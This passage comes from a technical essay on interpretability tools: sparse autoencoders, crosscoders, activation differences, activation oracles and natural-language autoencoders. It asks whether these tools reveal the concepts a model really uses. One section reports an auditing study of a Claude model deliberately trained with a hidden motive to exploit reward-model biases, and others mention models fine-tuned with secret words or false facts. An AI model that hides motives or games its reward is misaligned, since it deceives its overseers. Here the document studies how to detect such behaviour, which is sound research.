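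The models trained without "a beautiful five days" would be good ones to test. A researcher could look for a direction in their activations that separates common phrases treating a measurement as one thing, such as "five miles is", from those treating it as several, such as "five miles are". The researcher could then change the activation along that direction while the model reads "a beautiful five days". If the model's preference for the phrase fell while its preferences in unrelated sentences stayed the same, it would be using a variable from familiar phrases to handle a phrase it had never seen.

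By Bushnaq's standard, the model would then have a notion of a measurement as a single thing. It still wouldn't need a notion of the missing construction, just as the drawing layers don't need a notion of a unicorn. To find a notion of the construction, the researcher would have to identify a circuit that responds to the whole combination of article, adjective, numeral and noun, not just to each part. Dai and colleagues found weak evidence of shared variables. Deleting one phenomenon's indirect evidence lowered scores on related phenomena by 2.2 points on average, compared with 0.4 for unrelated ones. But related phenomena also shared more of the deleted sentences, so their scores could have dropped more even if each phenomenon had its own circuit.

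## How sparse autoencoders change the answer

To test whether a model uses a variable, researchers need a candidate direction, which they often take from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE's dictionary then determines whether they test one direction for "elephant" or fifty directions for separate attributes, and that dictionary depends on much more than the model.

### What the training objective rewards

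Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the main part of an SAE's training loss as

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation vector x as x̂. S(f) is the penalty on the strengths f, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The formula does not refer to the circuits that read x.

Suppose we train an SAE on the later layers of the animal-drawing model, which compute with fifty attributes. Let the giraffe's vector have length 1, with equal contributions of about 0.14 from all fifty attributes. Strengths can't be negative, so a dictionary of attributes needs two entries for each one, such as "furrier than average" and "less furry than average". This dictionary rebuilds the giraffe exactly with fifty active entries, whose strengths add up to 50 × 0.14, or about 7.1. A dictionary with a giraffe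 entry also rebuilds it exactly, with a total strength of 1. Training penalises total strength, so it favours a dictionary of animals if there is room for every animal, even though no drawing circuit takes "giraffe" as an input.

A larger dictionary makes the entries more specific. If a fat giraffe is an ordinary giraffe plus 0.5 of "fat", and the two directions are at right angles, the sparsity penalty is 1.5 for using both entries but only √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12, for using a single "fat giraffe" entry. Adding entries for old giraffes and for fat old giraffes lowers the penalty in the same way. Sharkey and colleagues point out that if researchers keep making a dictionary larger and sparser, it ends up with one entry per data point.

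In Bushnaq's second example, a model describes objects only by their size and how much they resemble a tree. An SAE might return "bush", "fir" and "house", because objects in the data cluster at those combinations. He concluded that an SAE shows only that the activations can be written as a sum of pieces, few of which are active at once. This doesn't establish whether the model computes with those pieces.

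### A dictionary that has to cover every subject

Another participant in the December 2023 discussion accepted this criticism for the drawing model, but not for language models. A language model does roughly one of its many tasks at a time, but its SAE has to cover all of them with a limited number of entries. A thousand entries for animals would leave less room for everything else, so the SAE may do better with fifty attributes instead. These would still be sparse across the whole training text, because most passages aren't about animals.

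The reply depends on the size of the dictionary. Suppose a model handles 100 subjects, each with 50 attributes and 1,000 things. At two entries per attribute and one per thing, the attributes take 10,000 entries and the things take 100,000. A dictionary of 20,000 entries has room only for the attributes. But the largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained had 131,072 entries, enough for all the things. According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers have since tried 16 million entries on OpenAI's GPT-4. Even with that many, replacing GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions made it predict text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

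At sizes in between, the dictionary would probably have entries for some animals and represent others by their attributes. An entry for a particular animal lowers the loss only when that animal comes up, so common animals get their own entries first. The dictionary might then have entries for "cat" and "dog" but represent an okapi by its attributes, even if the model stores all three in the same way.

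The reply also depends on fifty attributes being active at once. In a popular design called TopK, the SAE keeps only the k strongest entries on each input, and k is often a few dozen. If k is 32, an SAE with a dictionary of attributes has to leave out 18 of the elephant's fifty. This leaves 36% of the vector's squared length unexplained, whereas one elephant entry explains all of it. The limit on active entries therefore favours entries for whole animals, even though a limit on dictionary size may favour attributes, as argued in the reply.

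### Entries that split and decompose

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and added entries from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. If an added entry reduced the reconstruction error, it supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it increased the error, it duplicated information already there, as "elephant" does when added to a full set of attributes.

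Both things happened. For example, the SAE with 1,536 entries had an entry for the phrase "make sure", while the nearest entries in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to that entry.

Other entries in the larger dictionaries resembled several smaller-dictionary entries. To see whether such entries could be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in one of the dictionaries instead of on activations. The second SAE described each direction with about four pieces from a set of 2,304. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The entry for rugby broke down into sport, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. When the researchers gave a language model descriptions of an entry's pieces, it picked the right entry out of five 73%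 of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

This appears to support chanind's view that an elephant entry is just a set of attributes. But the pieces explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest could contain a label for Einstein, or more attributes that didn't fit into four pieces. The second SAE has the same bias as the first. It would probably describe an elephant made of fifty attributes by a few broad combinations, such as "large African mammal", rather than by the attributes the model's circuits use.

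Breaking down the large dictionary produced a smaller set of pieces, which closely resembled the entries of an ordinary SAE of about that size. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommended choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. That advice is reasonable for steering a model or detecting a topic, but it doesn't help to decide what the model's concepts are, because that answer shouldn't depend on the researcher's task.

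Even SAEs of the same size can learn different dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with about 131,000 dictionary entries, trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of feature strengths were more consistent than TopK SAEs.

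### General entries that go silent

An SAE can also hide a variable that the model uses. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for "mammal" and "elephant", and both have a value of 1 whenever the text is about an elephant. Two separate entries give a sparsity penalty of 2, while one entry that points halfway between the directions rebuilds the vector just as well with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Training can therefore lower the loss by adding the mammal direction to the elephant entry and switching the mammal entry off for elephants.

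Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this "feature absorption". They first produced it with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with a more general one, the SAE's entry for the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific one was present.

They found the same thing in the language model Gemma-2-2B. One SAE entry responded to most words that start with S, but not to "short", although the model could name that word's first letter. A separate entry for "short" responded instead. This entry's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main entry's was, but the entry was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of information that the word starts with S.

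Chanin and colleagues then removed the "short" entry's contribution, which greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter. When they removed everything in that contribution except the "starts with S" part, the effect was no longer significant. This is good evidence that the model was using "starts with S" on a word for which the corresponding entry was inactive.

Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate the problem with a diagram of an entry for words that begin with "e", except "elephant".

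In the elephant dispute, absorption means a dictionary can link a fact to the wrong concept. Suppose a circuit uses the concept "mammal" to infer that an elephant feeds its young on milk. If the mammal entry doesn't activate on elephants, a map of the circuit will show its input coming from the elephant entry. A researcher might then think the model had stored a fact about elephants in particular, when it had stored a general fact about mammals.

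### What each design assumes

Different kinds of SAE can also miss different concepts. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trace this to the encoder, which computes a weighted sum for each entry and then applies a non-linear step. In the original design, this step sets negative values to zero, so each entry is active only on one side of a flat boundary. An entry can then isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else.

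Suppose a model represents an elephant calf, an adult elephant and a giant elephant as lengths of 1, 2 and 3 along the same direction. A flat boundary can separate the calf from the other two, or the giant from the other two. It can't separate the adult from both, so no single entry of this kind can respond to adults alone.

TopK keeps only the strongest entries, so whether one entry is active depends on the others. Hindupur and colleagues show that this lets TopK separate some concepts that flat boundaries can't, if the concepts lie at different angles. But TopK uses the same number of entries for every input, and concepts can take up different numbers of dimensions. Earlier researchers found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, while other concepts take only one.

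Hindupur and colleagues designed a new SAE to handle both problems and report that it found concepts the others had missed. They argue that no design will be best for every model, and that researchers should choose one based on how the model arranges its concepts. But a researcher who is using the SAE to find out how a model represents elephants doesn't have that information yet. Finding an elephant entry with several designs would be somewhat better evidence than finding it with one, but the designs could also agree because they all reward sparsity.

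### The text used to train the SAE

An SAE's dictionary also depends on the text used to train it. The missing entry for refusal, mentioned earlier, comes from *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, which compared two SAEs trained on activations from the same chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. One was trained using general web text and the other using chat conversations. Earlier work had found a direction connected with refusing requests, so the researchers knew that a good dictionary should be able to describe it.

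The SAE trained on web text couldn't rebuild the refusal direction from a few interpretable entries. Its most relevant entry was too broad and steered the model less effectively than the refusal direction itself. The SAE trained on chat data did better on both tests, so the first SAE's weaker results came from its training data, not from the model.

This follows from the loss, which is an average over the SAE's training text. If the refusal direction matters in one passage in 100,000, failing to rebuild it adds very little to the average, and the SAE's training will use the entry for something more common. The model's own training may have strongly favored learning the same direction, because its developers trained it on many requests it should refuse.

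The text an SAE is trained on could also determine whether it learns a feature for elephants or only features for their attributes. An SAE trained only on books about animals, like one trained on animal drawings, will tend to learn a separate feature for each animal. An SAE of the same size trained on general text can use fewer of its features for animals, so it may represent them by their attributes. Two researchers could therefore study the same layer of the same model and disagree about whether it has an elephant feature, even if both trained their SAEs correctly.

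### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

An SAE might find an "elephant" feature because elephants form a cluster in the text, even if the network has learned nothing about them. One can test for this by giving the network random weights, training an SAE on its activations, and checking whether an "elephant" feature still appears.

A commenter in the 2023 discussion had already done this with collaborators on Pythia-70m, a small language model. The SAEs for the random network looked much worse than those for the trained one. Most entries responded to more than 10% of tokens, with no obvious pattern. The most interesting ones responded to a single token, such as "man". When the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised everything else, the best entries responded to small groups such as "make", "makes" and "making".

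Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found what looks like the opposite in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model explain each of 100 entries per SAE, then measured how well it could use the explanation to tell which tokens activated the entry. In many settings, random networks scored similarly to trained ones. But scores fell to about chance when every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so the test didn't give everything a high score.

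Both results can be right because the score measures whether an explanation predicts an entry's activity, not whether the entry reflects anything the network has learned. An entry that responds only to the word "man" can score highly because it is easy to describe accurately, but the commenter had found such single-token entries uninteresting. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. In random networks, entries typically responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in trained networks they responded to a wider range in later layers.

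Model size also matters. Heap and colleagues found a wider gap between trained and random networks in Pythia-70m, the model the commenter had used, than in the model with 6.9 billion parameters. The commenter also applied SAEs to the outputs of particular components, while Heap and colleagues applied them to the main stream of activations, which carries each word's vector from layer to layer. Single-token entries may be easier to find in the main stream.

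It is not surprising that a random network preserves some of this structure. If an activation vector is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of values and the columns of D are their directions, multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions change, but the sparse list z stays the same. An SAE might therefore find a clear "elephant" entry in a random network just because the word has its own vector. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones.

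Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and made parts of the SAE random instead. In one version, they froze the dictionary's directions at random values. In another, they let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. The restricted SAEs scored close to ordinary ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's answers.

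These results are worrying for the usual scores, but the version with movable directions is less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees, so a random direction that starts at right angles to "elephant" can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. That leaves plenty of room for learning. The version with completely fixed directions is a cleaner control.

### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

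Researchers can use artificial data to compare an SAE's dictionary with the one that generated the data. Korznikov and colleagues created vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, with about twenty active in each vector. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs they tested accounted for about 71% of the variance. Yet three designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong.

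An SAE could fail because its directions are wrong or because its encoder assigns the wrong strengths to good directions. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by replacing the encoder with a slower procedure that searches for the best sparse set of strengths for each input. They also tested new combinations of features, such as A with C after training on A with B and B with C.

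The slow procedure reached about 97% accuracy on new combinations when it used the true directions, even with 10,000 features. When it used the directions an SAE had learned, it did not do meaningfully better than the SAE's own encoder, so the main fault was in the SAE's dictionary of directions. An older method of learning dictionaries, which doesn't use an encoder, reached 92% on new combinations with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe. But with 5,000 features, its directions were also badly wrong.

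Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried the older method on Gemma-2-2B. A simple classifier using its output averaged 95.8% accuracy on eight text-classification tasks, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the model's raw activations. So the method is practical at that scale, but the tasks didn't test new combinations, and nobody knows the true directions in Gemma.

The artificial data also came from a single sparse dictionary, so there was one correct dictionary to find. The thousand-animal model has two dictionaries, and only the one for animals is sparse. A perfect method for learning sparse dictionaries would recover all thousand animals but miss furriness, which the circuit for allergies uses. Decomposing the weights is an attempt to avoid this problem by looking for circuits instead of a single dictionary.

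## Tools that compare or question a fine-tuned model

SAEs and methods that decompose the weights examine one model at a time, but a researcher who wants to know what fine-tuning added has to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. Training a separate SAE on each version is unreliable, because SAEs can learn different dictionaries even from the same activations. An entry that appears only in the fine-tuned model's dictionary may therefore have nothing to do with fine-tuning. Newer tools compare the two models directly or use a language model to describe activations in words.

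### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for a base model and its fine-tuned version. It takes both models' activations on the same text and produces one list of strengths, but each entry has two directions, one per model. Leaving out the fixed offsets, the reconstructions are

base activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ(base)

fine-tuned activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ(tuned)

If an entry's base direction has almost zero length, only the fine-tuned model uses that entry. Earlier researchers found many such entries and suggested that these entries were concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

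*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the sparsity penalty can produce these entries even when both models have the concept. The penalty multiplies each entry's strength by the sum of its two lengths, which causes two errors.

They call the first one complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length a to the base model's activation, and the crosscoder rebuilds it with length b. The loss from this part is

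(a − b)² + λb

which is smallest when b = a − λ/2, or when b is zero if a is less than λ/2. With λ at 0.4, a concept of length 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.15 in the base model gets a length of 0.8 in the first and zero in the second. It looks new, although fine-tuning only amplified it. A researcher could easily make this mistake about the personas behind emergent misalignment.

The second error, latent decoupling, can affect a concept that is equally strong in both models. One shared elephant entry with a length of 1 in each model adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Separate entries for the two models, each with a length of 1, also add 2. Because the penalty doesn't favor the shared entry, the dictionary may list one elephant concept that disappeared and a new one that replaced it. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this whose directions were identical.

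### Checking whether a "new" entry is new

Latent scaling tests whether an entry that seems to belong only to the fine-tuned model is also present in the base model. It finds the multiple of the entry that best fits each model's activations, then divides the base model's multiple by the fine-tuned model's. The ratio is near 0 for a new concept and near 1 for one that is equally present in both models. Calculating the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part that it missed shows which error occurred. A shrunken concept raises the ratio for the missed part, and a decoupled one raises it for the rebuilt part.

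They also trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no penalty on lengths and instead keeps only the strongest entries across a batch of inputs. Representing elephants with one shared entry takes up one place instead of the two needed for split entries, so training now favours the shared entry.

On Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the original crosscoder produced 3,176 entries that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Most failed the check, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only entries passed. Minder and colleagues also tested how much the entries affected predictions by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. From the BatchTopK crosscoder, they used the 3,176 entries that looked most specific to the chat model, judging by the lengths of their directions. Near the start of a response, adding the half that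 looked more specific reduced the difference from the chat model's predictions by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by only 6%. With the original crosscoder, the half that looked more specific reduced the difference no more than the other half did.

The BatchTopK entries included several for refusing requests, one for questions about the model's own feelings and one for false statements by the user. But the dictionary was incomplete. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder couldn't rebuild accounted for at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the part it could.

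Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one that now responds to different inputs. This limit matters more for the elephant dispute.

A crosscoder could also miss what fine-tuning adds in the Scrabble test. Before fine-tuning, the elephant direction is made up of fifty equal attributes and has length 1. Adding "high-scoring" at the same strength increases its length to √(51/50), or about 1.01. If "high-scoring" had a separate entry, the fine-tuned model's share of the penalty would be 1.14 instead of 1.01, so training favours adding it to the existing elephant entry. BatchTopK favours this too, because a combined entry uses one place instead of two. The researcher would see an elephant entry shared by both models and nothing new, unless they noticed that the entry's directions in the two models differ by 8 degrees.

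There is some evidence that crosscoders miss changes in practice. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares methods on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. A method succeeds on a model if it finds a dictionary entry that reflects the fine-tuning and changes the model's behaviour as expected. BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on about half of the models. The paper's own method, which reserves part of the dictionary for differences between the base and fine-tuned models, succeeded on all ten.

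"Shared" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies the method to unrelated models, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Their activation spaces have nothing in common, so a shared entry means only that something in each model varies with the same texts. If one model had a label for elephants and the other had only their attributes, the two would still share an elephant entry.

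### Subtracting one model from the other

A simpler method is to run both models on the same text and subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) did this with 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens.

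They then interpreted the difference in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt to see which words the model predicted next, and they added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model wrote an answer. One model had learned a preference for cats from a fine-tuning dataset made up only of number sequences. For this model, the predicted words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference during a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the answer mentioned cats.

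The study covered 33 fine-tuned models, including models trained on false facts, harmful advice and a game with a secret word. An AI agent received these readings and could send five prompts to each pair of models. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, and for 82% when it sent no prompts. The best agent without the readings identified the subject for 39%, even with fifty prompts. The top two grades required specific details, and the agent with the readings earned one of them for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other agent.

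The researchers suspect this works because of overfitting. If every fine-tuning example is about baking cakes, the model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards cakes on every input. When the researchers undid the shift, all three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

They therefore warn against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as typical. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the signal considerably, and when the amounts were equal, the agents generally couldn't identify the subject. Mixing in ordinary text also made some models, most clearly Llama 3.2 1B, learn the false facts less well, so weaker learning may explain part of the weaker signal.

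Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, although it changes a model's behaviour a great deal and the BatchTopK crosscoder found many entries for it. The choice of text may explain part of this, because about 40% of those entries responded mainly to the markers that separate turns in a conversation, which ordinary web text doesn't contain. A concept that responds only to particular inputs adds almost nothing to an average over unrelated text. For example, a concept active at strength 1 in one passage out of 10,000 adds 0.0001.

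In the Scrabble test, the difference on unrelated text might therefore suggest "Scrabble" or "animals", which describe the dataset's subject rather than a concept attached to elephants. The difference on a sentence about elephants would be more useful. If the old directions stayed where they were, it would be exactly "high-scoring". But subtraction removes everything the two models have in common, including the fifty old attributes and any label, so it can show which attribute is new but not what it is attached to.

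### Asking another model what the activations contain

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study on about a million examples. The oracle receives a question with a row of placeholder tokens, and the researchers add one activation vector to the oracle's own activations at each placeholder. The training questions covered a model's instructions, properties of a text (such as whether a review was positive), and the words before or after the point the activations came from.

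The oracles weren't trained on activations from fine-tuned models, but they could still recover some facts that fine-tuning had added. In one test, researchers taught models six facts about each of 100 invented people, such as a favourite food. They then gave the oracles the fine-tuned models' activations from a sentence containing only the person's name. Oracles for the open-weight models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly. An oracle's failure to find a fact is therefore very weak evidence that the model hasn't learned it.

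*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) points out that these tools may reconstruct the input text from the activations and then answer from that text. On existing tests, a language model given only the text did at least as well as the tools. The prompt therefore gives only the name, because an oracle that answers "elephant" when the prompt contains the word "elephant" reveals little about the model.

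Karvonen and colleagues also report that their oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when their confidence is low. Their method poses another problem for comparing models because it rescales every inserted vector to the size of the oracle's own activation, so a tiny difference between two models enters at the same strength as a large one.

### An oracle that stopped naming its own concept

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles trained on a fine-tuned model's activations were especially bad at interpreting that model, contrary to what one would expect. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which the model gives clues to a secret word without saying it. The words were "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". They then trained oracles on activations from these copies and asked the oracles for the secret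 word.

The effect was clearest when the copies gave helpful clues and their fine-tuning data contained only the game. An oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same secret word only 35%. When one model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secret words, the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. Every oracle did worse on copies that refused to give clues, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

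Linear probes could still identify the secret word from the game-playing models' activations with more than 98% accuracy, even when the models were doing arithmetic. But the probes were trained and tested on examples from the same fine-tuned copies, so a probe could reach that accuracy by recognising which copy produced the activations, without finding anything that means "leaf".

Bersia and Gaintseva also trained probes on the oracles' own activations. In the last layer they measured, the probes were roughly 90% accurate or better when the oracle was given activations from the game, and 60% to 70% accurate when it was given activations from unrelated requests, where guessing would give 20%. For activations from the game, probes on oracles trained on the fine-tuned copies were about as accurate as probes on the original oracle. This suggests that the oracles' activations contained information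 about the word that was missing from their answers. The evidence is not conclusive, because the probes used activations averaged over the oracle's answer. If an oracle consistently answered "tree" when the word was "leaf", a probe could learn to predict "leaf" from that wrong answer.

The researchers got better evidence by removing the changes that oracle training had made to layers 18 to 23, which made the correct word more likely again. Those changes therefore contribute to the failure, although the researchers haven't identified the circuit responsible.

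One plausible reason for the blind spot is that "leaf" never helped the oracle during training. If every activation from the "leaf" model contains a trace of the word, that trace can't help to distinguish a positive review from a negative one, or one set of instructions from another, so training can teach the oracle to ignore it. This would also fit the finding that the effect was clearest when the fine-tuning data contained only the game, since narrow fine-tuning leaves the strongest constant trace. Bersia and Gaintseva didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the oracle has the same problem as the imagined elephant models, because its training data was full of "leaf" and never singled it out.

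### Descriptions without a question

An oracle's question can suggest an answer. Asked whether a vector is about elephants, it may say yes because the question mentions them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this with a pair of language models. The first turns an activation vector h into a written description, and the second turns the description back into a vector ĥ. Training rewards both for making

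‖h − ĥ‖²

small. The pair start by learning from summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, which lets them explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raises this to between 60% and 80%.

The researchers tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. An AI agent that could read the autoencoder's descriptions discovered, without access to the model's training data, that the model knew it was exploiting reward-model errors. An SAE didn't reliably help. It had an entry for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

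That is an advantage over a dictionary, which can only return entries it has learned. But the autoencoder's training started from the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. The result also depended on the layer. The output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, so a researcher who used only that layer might have concluded that the general concept was absent.

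The descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more reliable when they were about general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several positions in the text. They recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and testing these by other means. They also suggest that a model may hold information it can't put into words, which this method would miss.

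In the elephant example, the second model is a language model and can link the word "elephant" to size, greyness and a trunk. It could therefore turn either "an elephant" or "a big grey African mammal with a trunk" into nearly the same vector, so good reconstruction from either description doesn't show which of these variables the circuits use.

### One fine-tuned model, several answers

Suppose the thousand-animal model has learned "high-scoring" in the Scrabble test. Nobody has run these tools on such a model, but how each one works suggests what it would find.

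| Tool | "Elephant" | "High-scoring" | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder with a sparsity penalty | Present in both models, or wrongly new | Probably no entry of its own | Old concepts look new |
| BatchTopK crosscoder | Present in both models | Probably no entry of its own | Small changes disappear into existing entries |
| Difference on unrelated text | Absent | Absent, though "Scrabble" may appear | Finds the subject of the dataset, not the concept |
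| Difference on text about elephants | Absent, because it didn't change | New | Anything both models share disappears |
| Oracle trained on the base model | Present | Present, if the oracle can name it | Guesses from the question or the input text |
| Oracle trained on the fine-tuned model | Present | Present or wrongly absent | Ignores what was constant in its training |
| Natural-language autoencoder | Present | Possibly mentioned | Invents details |
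| Linear probe on both models | Present in both models | New | May detect something correlated with the concept |

The tools variously classify "elephant" as new, present, or absent, although its fifty attributes are the same before and after fine-tuning. Some of these results are compatible. A crosscoder that finds the elephant in both models and a subtraction that finds no elephant are both correct, because an unchanged concept should cancel out in the subtraction.

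Adding a label for each animal would leave the table almost unchanged. Each tool could still find "elephant" or miss it for the same reasons, so chanind couldn't use any of these results to determine whether the model has the label he requires. A researcher could remove all the attributes from an elephant's vector and ask an oracle what remains. But with the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues built, the rescaling would amplify even a trace of numerical noise to full strength, and the oracle might well name an animal anyway. Its answers would be informative only if they differed from its answers for random vectors.
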